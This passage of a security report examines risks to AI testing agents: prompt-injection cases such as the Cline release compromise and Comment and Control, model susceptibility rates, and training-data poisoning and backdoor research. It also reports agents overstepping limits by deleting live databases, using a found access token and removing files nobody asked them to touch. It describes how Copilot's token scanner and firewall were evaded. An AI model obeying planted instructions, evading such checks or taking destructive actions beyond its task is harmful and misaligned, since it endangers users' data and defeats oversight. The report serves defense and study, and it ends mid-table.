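Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026, followed up three times without getting it fixed, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. According to its *Post-mortem*, Cline then deleted the wrong npm token. It checked a management page that showed no active tokens, so it believed it had finished. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials.

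On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. That is about the number to expect for a package with some 90,000 downloads a week, the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. The impact could have been much worse, because the same route exposed tokens that Cline's editor extension relied on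 until Cline replaced them on February 9. Khan says the extension had 5 million installs.

#### Which links have evidence behind them

A prompt injection probably caused the tampered release, but part of the chain of events is inferred. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. It shows that someone tried the attack on Cline's real repository on January 28, before Khan went public. The issue's title closely followed Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public copy of the project.

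| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could start an agent with a command line | The workflow file and Cline's own account | Documented |
| The agent would obey a planted title | Khan's tests in a copy of the project | Documented, in the copy |
| Someone tried this on the real project | The archived issue | Documented |
| The attempt worked and altered the shared cache | Unusual failures in the nightly job from January 31 to February 3 | Inferred |
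| The npm token leaked by this route | The anonymous message and the token's later use | Inferred |
| The person who opened the issue published the release | The account's history and the timing | Inferred |
| Someone used an exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation and the package itself | Documented |

According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Bargury is highly confident that the person behind the archived issue also published the release. He thinks the release was probably a bug hunter's demonstration, because its payload was harmless. Khan is more cautious and calls the sorting workflow the most obvious way in.

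#### Why the case matters for testing

Cline's agent sorted issues and did not write or run tests, but a testing agent also reads text written by strangers, has a command line and often shares a runner or cache with jobs that publish software. Cline writes that giving a model a command line in such a setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

Cline decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no command line. That is reasonable for an agent that applies labels, but a testing agent is harder to fix because it has to execute code. The shop would have to limit what that code can reach.

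### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Cline could have known about the risk, because the security company Aikido described the same weakness on December 4, 2025, 17 days before Cline added the workflow. Rein Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that projects were inserting the text of issues and pull requests into prompts for agents that held powerful tokens. Claude's and OpenAI's CI tools normally run only for users with write access to the project, but each has a setting that removes this restriction, and Cline had used the one in Claude's tool.

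Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent, had the weakness too. The sorting agent could edit issues, so a planted instruction could make it publish a secret in an issue's text. Daelman's team demonstrated this in a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. That number is harder to assess than the Google case because Aikido doesn't name the companies and sells a scanner for this kind of flaw.

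In April 2026, Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins researchers, disclosed Comment and Control, which extended the attack to three companies' agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* summarizes it, and ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's own account. The attack gets its name because GitHub carries both the instruction in and the stolen secret out, so the attacker needs no server.

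| Agent | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The pull request's title went into the prompt, and the agent could run any command with secrets in reach | Blocked one command, added warnings, paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue titles and comments went into the prompt of an agent that could post publicly | Paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | The agent read hidden text in an issue that a user had assigned to it | First closed the report, then paid $500 |

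Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". However, the tool is meant to check pull requests for security problems, and those that most need checking come from people the project doesn't know.

### How common are such attacks?

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for text that readers of the page can't see but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for some other job, and 8 to forge its verdict. They found another four attacks in README files.

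In 24 of the 43 attacks, the attackers addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually one that sorted issues, and in nine they used the names of that agent's tools or output fields. Some of the attackers were probably researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers favor. In November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still readable, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed.

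The true number of attacks is higher, perhaps much higher, because Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text. The issue that targeted Cline had its instruction in the visible title, so it wouldn't be among the 43. Their data also include only a small sample of comments from recent months. Still, the shop's agent is unlikely to encounter an attack in an average week. Large projects that run agents on every new issue have more reason to worry, as 19 of the 43 attacks targeted Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

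### How often do current models obey?

Most published rates come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) reports those for Claude Fable 5, from June. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in July, gives those for Opus 5. In an independent check, Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, with imitation tools and one response per attack from each model.

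| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General, strong attacks | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
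| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Real attacks from GitHub | 1 | 19% | Nakibly and Babo |
| GPT-5.6-terra; Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 | Real attacks from GitHub | 1 | 0% | Nakibly and Babo |

An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on what has worked or failed. The rates depend heavily on the attacker and the setting, so the rows aren't directly comparable. For example, it would be surprising if Opus 4.8 were worse at coding securely than Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting malicious attacks, which suggests that the fivefold difference between them may not mean much.

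The newest models seem much harder to redirect than those of a year ago. The exception in the replay was GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest model tested, which obeyed eight of the 43 attacks. Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort issues. Projects that run an agent on every issue have a good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so its result may be a better guide to everyday risk than the other models' zeros.

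#### Why a low rate can still be unsafe

If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that worked, at least one of 200 independent attempts at one target would succeed about 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, however. If they were, Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% per attempt would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 34% and 63%. Presumably nearly all attempts fail in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds within the first few.

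This is only partly reassuring, because a low average can include a few attacks that work almost every time. Cline's agent ran on Opus 4.5, the model with the 4.7% rate, and it followed the instruction in Khan's planted title in every test. Coding agents routinely install packages, so the request may not have looked like an attack.

Attackers can also practice in private. Khan copied the project and ran the same workflow with a personal API key, without changing anything on Cline's side. An attacker who does this can make hundreds of attempts without alerting anyone, then open one issue on the real project. For a public workflow, the success rate after many attempts is therefore probably more relevant than the rate for a single attempt.

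### Which defenses hold up?

Better-trained models help, but they sometimes resist hidden instructions by returning no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items in the replay, and to 6 of them even after the researchers removed the hidden text. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, says that combining Opus 5 with detectors and Claude Code's automatic check on actions brings the attack success rate to about zero. But OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

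#### Filtering the input

Removing hidden comments before the model reads an issue stopped all eight successful attacks in the replay. It would not have stopped the attack on Cline, where the instruction was visible. It also removes useful text. Of the hidden text for AI agents that Nakibly and Babo found, only 2% was hostile, and most came from projects coordinating their own agents. They recommend filtering by author, so that a project removes outsiders' hidden text and keeps its own.

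Filters that look for suspicious content can flag far more harmless text than attacks. A search for typical attack phrases turned up 123 candidates after initial cleaning, but 116 were false alarms, including bug reports and discussions about prompt injection. Language models labeled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 were, and they put 11 real attacks in another category.

#### Separating the reader from the actor

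A team can also split the work between an agent that reads the untrusted text but has no tools and a second agent that has tools but never sees the text. The protection depends on what the first agent sends the second, because a free-form summary may include the attacker's instruction.

In the shop, the reader could extract the price, the discount and the amount charged from a customer's complaint. These are all numbers, so they can't carry an instruction to print the publishing token, but they can still be false. A stranger could report that an item priced at 50 with a 20 percent discount should cost 30, so the agent writing the test would still need to take its expected value from the shop's own description. Zhu and colleagues point to research systems such as CaMeL that restrict what untrusted text can cause an agent to do, but they didn't test any of them.

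#### Removing secrets and tools

Isbarov and colleagues tested several changes to the CI configuration against nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks that still worked | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token in the copied project | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
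| All three of these | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Keeping the token out of the copied project takes one line of configuration and had no downside in this test, so there is little reason not to do it. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts that relied on the command line but none of the four attacks that manipulated the agent's judgment. Limiting automatic review to trusted authors stopped every attack because all of them came from outsiders, but it also leaves outsiders without automatic review.

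With only nine attacks, the exact scores don't mean much, but they fit a plausible pattern in which removing secrets protects them but doesn't prevent false verdicts. Preventing those requires a different defense, such as rerunning protected tests.

#### What happened when attackers adapted

These scores come from fixed attacks, and a real attacker would adjust to the defense. GitHub had given its Copilot agent three protections beyond the model's training. GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned changes for tokens before they left the machine, and limited network access with a firewall. Guan got past all three by reading the secrets from neighboring processes, encoding them so the scanner didn't recognize them, and sending them out through GitHub, which the firewall had to allow.

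Anthropic's fix for its tool blocked the command Guan used. Guan points out that another common command gives the same result, and recommends listing an agent's permitted actions rather than forbidden ones. A short list of permitted commands works well for a review agent but is weaker for an agent that runs tests, because the permitted test command can execute whatever the test file contains.

#### Human approval

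If a maintainer had to approve each run, they could block every attack in Isbarov and colleagues' study by refusing, but approving a run would leave the agent as exposed as before. Hidden text makes the decision harder because the agent reads text in the issue that the maintainer can't see. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a person had to assign the issue to the agent but saw only a harmless request. People who are asked for approval often also get into the habit of giving it, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed.

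Approval probably works better just before publication, where requests are rare and the stakes are obvious, but it also has to protect the publishing credential. Cline told Khan that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval, but whoever published version 2.3.0 had the token and could skip that step. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and publishes only through its CI service. The shop could do the same and move publishing into a separate job that runs no agent and reuses no files from jobs that run one.

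## What can poisoned training data do to a model that writes tests?

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a company trains a model on. This happens earlier than a prompt injection, which has to reach the agent while it works. The shop could then have a compromised agent even if its repository, packages and runner were all clean, and so could every other customer of the same model.

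No published experiment seems to have poisoned a model to make it write bad tests, so the threat has to be inferred from experiments on code generators and agents. That inference is fairly safe for harmful commands, because a testing agent writes and runs code like any other coding agent. It is weaker for wrong expected values in tests, which none of these experiments tried to plant.

### Biases and backdoors

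Poisoning can give a model a general bias, which affects its ordinary work, or a backdoor, which acts only when a particular trigger appears in the input.

*Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (2024) describes training examples that keep the task description but replace the code with an insecure version. A model trained on them may write insecure code when a developer asks for something similar. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023) points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's prompts, because an ordinary request triggers the attack.

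A backdoor is harder to use because its trigger has to get into the model's input, but it is also harder to find. The table shows what each could do to the tests for the shop's discount function.

| Effect | General bias | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a security check | The model rarely tests whether the function rejects discounts over 100 percent, which would make the price negative | It omits this test only in projects that mention a certain payment company |
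| Prefers a package | It suggests the attacker's money package for most price calculations | It suggests the package only when a file path contains the shop's name |
| Accepts a faulty result | It usually copies expected values from the code, so it writes 30 | It normally writes 40, but writes 30 next to a certain comment |

The backdoor in the last row would be most useful to an attacker who can also contribute code. A pull request could contain both a flaw and the comment, and the agent's test would then pass the flawed code. An attacker who couldn't add a flaw would have to hope that the shop already had a profitable bug.

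The bias in the same row would be very hard to recognize as an attack, because unpoisoned models also write fault-enforcing tests, as Charoosaei and colleagues found.

### Where the poison gets in

Companies pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of selected examples. For agents, these examples are often transcripts of what an agent read and did during a task.

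Pretraining data is the easiest training data for outsiders to reach. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists four ways to poison it: publishing poisoned repositories, submitting pull requests to popular projects, posting code on developer forums, and inflating a repository's stars so that more people use it. To poison fine-tuning data directly, an attacker would usually have to supply some of it, for example as a contractor. Poison may also pass from one model to the next when companies train on model-written text, a route that *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) investigates.

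### How much poison does it take?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very expensive to poison. The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

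Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

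Writing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could want, and a developer would notice at once that it had ruined the shop's tests. Souly and colleagues also measured the effect without the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they left open whether the backdoor would survive that training.

#### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The attack succeeded if the agent tried to download and run the attacker's script. The attacker can change this script at any time, so a backdoor planted years earlier could still deliver new malware.

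The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as messages describing a code change, that presented running the command as normal in a certain situation. The two triggers were a rare string of characters and any file path containing a company's name. The victim's own machine would supply such a path. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the clean training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

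| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success, but it may make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A rate of 92.7% is possible even if a single attempt works only about 8% of the time.

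The amount of poison was also much larger than in the earlier study. One thousandth of this training set is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when the poison was reduced to about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier amount. So a few hundred documents might be enough for an unreliable backdoor of this kind, but it is not established that 250 are enough to attack agents.

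Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. But all three were tiny compared with the models most developers use, and commercial models go through far more training after pretraining, so it would be risky to assume that the trend either continues or stops.

#### Adding clean data can make poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made poisoned data more effective. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. All the requests came from a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

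Another of their experiments, closer to testing, used poisoned examples in which an assistant gamed the criterion for judging its work after being told that its only goal was to pass a grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest clean, the rate was 15.7%. The questions had nothing to do with software, so the result doesn't show that such a model would cheat on tests, but the instruction is close to what developers tell testing agents every day.

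Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built data, and unrelated clean data often had no such effect. Still, a company that checks a batch of data by training a model on it alone could conclude it is harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with its other training data.

### How a compromised environment poisons transcripts

Companies often have a strong "teacher" agent perform many tasks and then train a cheaper "student" on its transcripts. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to attack this process: supplying poisoned transcripts, publishing a model that already has a backdoor, and compromising the environment where the teacher works. They used one benchmark of customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, and another of tasks on websites. In both, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside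 server.

An attacker who supplied transcripts directly needed few poisoned ones. In the customer-service tasks, adding 100 poisoned transcripts to about 4,000 clean ones made the agent leak data in 97.1% of tasks when the trigger was present. With 80 poisoned transcripts the rate was 1.0%, and with 40 it was zero. The abrupt jump suggests that the exact threshold depends on details of the training, so 100 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

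Backdoors in published models also persisted. After the researchers fine-tuned these models on thousands of clean examples, the models still leaked data in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in all of the web tasks. Poisoned examples had made up 25% or 50% of the models' earlier training data, and a backdoor trained with a smaller share might not last as long.

The third attack needs no access to the training data at all. In the customer-service version, it works like this:

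1. The attacker controls a tool that the teacher uses, here a service that logs actions for compliance, and adds an instruction to the tool's replies.
2. The teacher obeys the instruction and sends the customer's details to the attacker's server while working on its task.
3. The developer adds the transcript to the training data. The leak is easy to miss because the teacher can still finish the task.
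4. The student learns from the transcript that sending the details is the right response to the tool's text.

The researchers trained a student model on 4,000 transcripts, 200 of which contained the leak. The student then leaked data in 100% of tasks that contained the same text, and it completed about twice as many tasks as before training. In the web version, the attacker hid the instruction in the code of web pages. About 54,000 transcripts passed two stages of automatic quality checks, including 1,242 poisoned ones, and the student leaked data in 91.7% of tasks.

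Because the trigger is an injected instruction, the student might have obeyed it even without poisoned training. Before training, it obeyed in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks, so training apparently made it much more obedient. But part of the increase may reflect greater skill. The web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks before training, and an agent that can barely use a browser may also fail to carry out an attacker's instruction. A student trained on clean transcripts would have been a better comparison.

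Poisoned training data could make a testing model more likely to obey injected instructions. Suppose a company trains a cheap testing model on transcripts of a stronger agent that ran the tests of thousands of public repositories. An attacker could create some of those repositories and put an instruction in an error message. If the same message later appeared in a package's test output, the company's model would be more likely to obey it than if the transcripts had been clean.

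The teachers in these experiments were open models from 2024, and many current models resist injections much better. A teacher that followed one planted instruction in fifty would have to encounter about 5,000 of them to produce 100 poisoned transcripts. That is a lot for one attacker, but automated data collection can visit a great many pages.

### When an attacker supplies the labels

Training meant to make a model safer can also go wrong if an attacker controls what counts as correct. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model not to invent package names. The model answers programming questions, and software looks up every package name on PyPI. Training then makes the model more likely to use names found there and less likely to use names that are missing. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of invented names from 21.2%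 to 2.6% with no loss in average coding performance. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average coding score dropped by about four points.

The method looks up names on PyPI to tell real packages from invented ones. If an attacker registers an invented name before training starts, the lookup succeeds and training reinforces the name it should have suppressed, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake.

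The effect on that one name could be large. In an example from Spracklen and colleagues, two valid package names went from almost never appearing to being almost certain to appear. If a hostile package received the same treatment, a name the model occasionally hallucinated could become its usual answer. The researchers raise this problem but report no experiment with hostile names.

By Churilov's count, people register only about 1% of invented names within six months, so nearly all the labels would still be right and the training would probably reduce the total risk. The remaining risk could still be large if the attacker chose the names that models invent most often. Spracklen and colleagues recommend using a saved copy of the registry that somebody has checked for such registrations. Checking all of PyPI would be a huge job, but the trainers only need to check the names their model produces,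 starting with recently registered packages that few people use.

### Which defenses would help?

*Beware EviLLM* (2026) argues that poisoning is a rather weak attack, because the attacker needs some control over the training data, the developer can clean the data, and the model's behavior is fixed after training. The paper proposes a rival attack that works through a compromised browser or user account, so stressing these drawbacks helps its case. The attacker does need some control over the training data, although control over a web page or tool may be enough. The model's fixed behavior matters less if the backdoor downloads a script that the attacker can rewrite. It is harder to judge how well developers can clean their data.

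#### Provenance

Knowing where a model came from is most useful when a team would otherwise download one from an unknown source. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into two open-weight models for coding agents. When a trigger appeared in a tool's output, the agent issued the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of cases. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a team choosing a model by score could have picked a poisoned one.

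The shop can avoid this by getting its model from the original developer, unless the developer was deceived too, as in the pretraining experiment, where everyone except the person who planted the documents was honest. The shop can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it has to rely on the developer's checks.

#### Screening the data

Boisvert and colleagues ran the transcripts from their compromised environments through four models that detect unsafe content. On the web transcripts, the best detector flagged 69.3% of the poisoned ones and no clean ones, but filtering with it would still have left more than 370 poisoned transcripts in the data. On the customer-service transcripts, the detector that caught the most poisoned ones found only 20.8% of them and also flagged half of the clean ones. These detectors weren't designed to find poisoned transcripts, so a specialized one might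 do better.

An attacker can also adapt to the monitor that screens training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training examples meant to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to Anthropic's own. Claude succeeded after enough tries, mostly with fiction and role-play. The setup favored the attacker, who could practice against the monitor, and Anthropic also uses other defenses.

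People who inspect training data may be unable to detect some kinds of poisoning. Anthropic reports that a model can pass on a preference for owls, or even misaligned behavior, to another model trained on its output, even when that output looks completely harmless. This happened only when both models came from the same base model, so it matters most to companies that train new models on the output of closely related ones.

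Screening should work better against crude attacks. All the documents in the pretraining experiment led to the same download command, so a developer might well find it by searching for unfamiliar addresses that appear unusually often. Examples with wrong expected values would contain no suspicious command. Catching them would require working out the right answer for each test, which is the oracle problem again.

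#### Behavioral tests and further training

A team can detect a general bias in a model by giving it many tasks and examining the results. If a model recommended the attacker's package in 1% of its tests, there would be about a 95% chance of the package appearing at least once in 300 generated tests. Somebody would still have to recognize the package as suspicious. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a way to detect poisoning without access to the model's internals. However, a scan for vulnerabilities would probably miss a wrong expected value, because an incorrect number in a test file is not a vulnerability.

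Behavioral tests are much weaker against backdoors because only the attacker knows the trigger. On ordinary shell tasks, the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned never issued the malicious command, and their scores on general benchmarks were within one point of the clean model's. Boisvert and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught every attack but flagged at least 97% of the harmless tasks too.

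More training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one of their backdoors. But when Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a poisoned agent for completing clean tasks, its success rate rose by about ten percentage points and it still leaked data in 99.6% of tasks with the trigger. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and leaking data didn't prevent it from finishing.

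#### Checking the tests themselves

The shop can do little about the model's training, but it can check what the model produces, and those checks work whether or not anyone poisoned the data. A reviewer who calculates 20 percent off 50 will reject an expected value of 30. A list of approved packages blocks the attacker's package however often the model suggests it, and a backdoor that downloads a script can't steal a publishing token that isn't on the runner.

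A missing security test is harder to notice, because a reviewer sees only the tests that exist. The shop could keep a short list of checks that every price function needs, including one for discounts over 100 percent, and compare each new test file with that list.

A second model, preferably from another company, can help with the review. But companies train on much of the same public web, so the same poisoned pages could reach both models. A written description of the discount, or a person who knows how it should work, is a more independent check.

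If the runner's log shows a generated test trying to download a script from an unknown address, the shop should first look for planted text in the repository and its packages, which is a more likely cause than poisoned training data. If it finds none, deleting the test may not solve the problem, because the model could write the same command again in the next project.

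## How can a generated test cause damage with the access it already has?

A test is a program, so it can do anything the account it runs under permits. If the shop's runner can delete customer records, send email and charge cards, so can every test the agent writes. No security check fails, because the account has permission to do all of these things.

An order confirmation test could email 5,000 real customers, and a refund test could send real money. An infinite loop can fill the runner's memory or disk, and a load test aimed at the wrong address can take the live shop offline. Most of the published evidence is about deleted data.

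### A cleanup step that drops the live tables

Suppose the shop has corrected its discount function. The agent now tests the checkout with a real database instead of a mock:

```python
@pytest.fixture
def database():
    engine = create_engine(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
    shop_tables.create_all(engine)   # create any missing tables
    yield engine                     # the test runs here
    shop_tables.drop_all(engine)     # clean up

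def test_discounted_price(database):
    add_customer(database, "test-customer", percent=20)
    assert checkout_price(database, "test-customer", 50) == 40
```

The first function prepares a database for the test and drops all the shop's tables afterward. It takes the database's address from `DATABASE_URL`, an environment variable (a setting stored outside the code). On the developer's laptop, the variable points to a scratch database, and the test works. On the runner, it points to the live database, because the same job later publishes the shop and updates the live tables.

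| Step | Effect on the live database | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | None, since the address and password are valid | None |
| Create missing tables | None, since they all exist | None |
| Add a customer | One invented customer among the real ones | None |
| Check the price | None | Passes, because the result is 40 |
| Clean up | Every table disappears, with all customers and orders | None, because no error occurs |

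pytest reports one passed test, which is correct, since the function does return 40. The oracle covers only the price. If somebody runs the test again, it passes again, because the second step creates new, empty tables.

A reviewer might not notice the problem either, because cleaning up after a test is good practice and the dangerous value isn't in the test file.

Making the live database unreachable from the machine that runs the tests would have prevented the loss, because the test would have stopped with a connection error before it reached the cleanup step. Changing the third line to `create_engine("sqlite://")`, which creates a temporary database in memory, would also have saved the data, but only from this test. The next test the agent writes may read the variable again.

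People have made this mistake without AI. In 2010, a GitHub engineer was upgrading the company's CI setup when a configuration error pointed it at the live database. GitHub's *Today's Outage* explains that the test suite destroyed and recreated its database before every run, so it did the same to the live one. The first fix GitHub planned was to make production machines unreachable from the test machine.

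### Attack or mistake?

An attacker could ask for the same script on purpose. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, separates direct attacks from indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user asks for a prohibited action or presents it as necessary for the task. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text for the agent to read, as in prompt injection. The cleanup example involved neither, because the developer asked for a test and the agent wrote a reasonable one for the wrong environment.

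The code can be identical in all three cases, so reading it may not reveal whether anyone meant harm. As with the publishing token, limiting what the test can reach helps whatever the cause. But an attacker would also look for other targets, including the backups, so protection that is adequate against accidents may fail against a deliberate attack.

### Three cases in which agents destroyed data

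None of the following incidents happened during a test run, but each shows a way in which a test could do similar damage.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports, based on Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent changes to live systems at the time, but the agent could still change the database.

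In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, in a post under the name lifeof_jer titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the agent took nine seconds to delete the database and its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

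The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes, when its credentials didn't match, according to Notebookcheck. Gizmochina reports that the agent then found an access token in another file and used it to delete a storage volume. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane first described rebuilding records from payments, calendars and email, but Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

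The case closest to the cleanup example came in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, retells a developer's account from Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of the table structure. For this comparison, Prisma clears a "shadow database" and rebuilds the tables there from saved instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database.

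Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing after the rebuild because the saved instructions were out of date. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer it was at fault. This was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

Agents also delete ordinary files by accident. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one such case. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another, so a test that deletes its own temporary folder could also delete real files if that folder contained a junction to them.

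In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count alone also doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because that would require knowing how many times they did similar work safely.

### How often do agents do more than the task requires?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks and checked for actions the user hadn't authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious junk and an old settings file that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the file.

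Across about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped 5.4% to 27.7% of the time, depending on the agent and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a person rechecked 50 runs and found that only about three quarters of the flagged ones were real violations.

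Stating the limits in the request seems to help, but it's unclear how much. In a set of 76 tasks, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request said what it was allowed to touch, and overstepped in 17.1% of runs when that passage was missing. In a larger, more varied set of tasks, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish a task correctly but cause damage along the way. In one example, a user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent meets these requirements by emptying the source file after the first run, which the user never asked it to do.

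| Agent | Finished the task | Finished and caused harm | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
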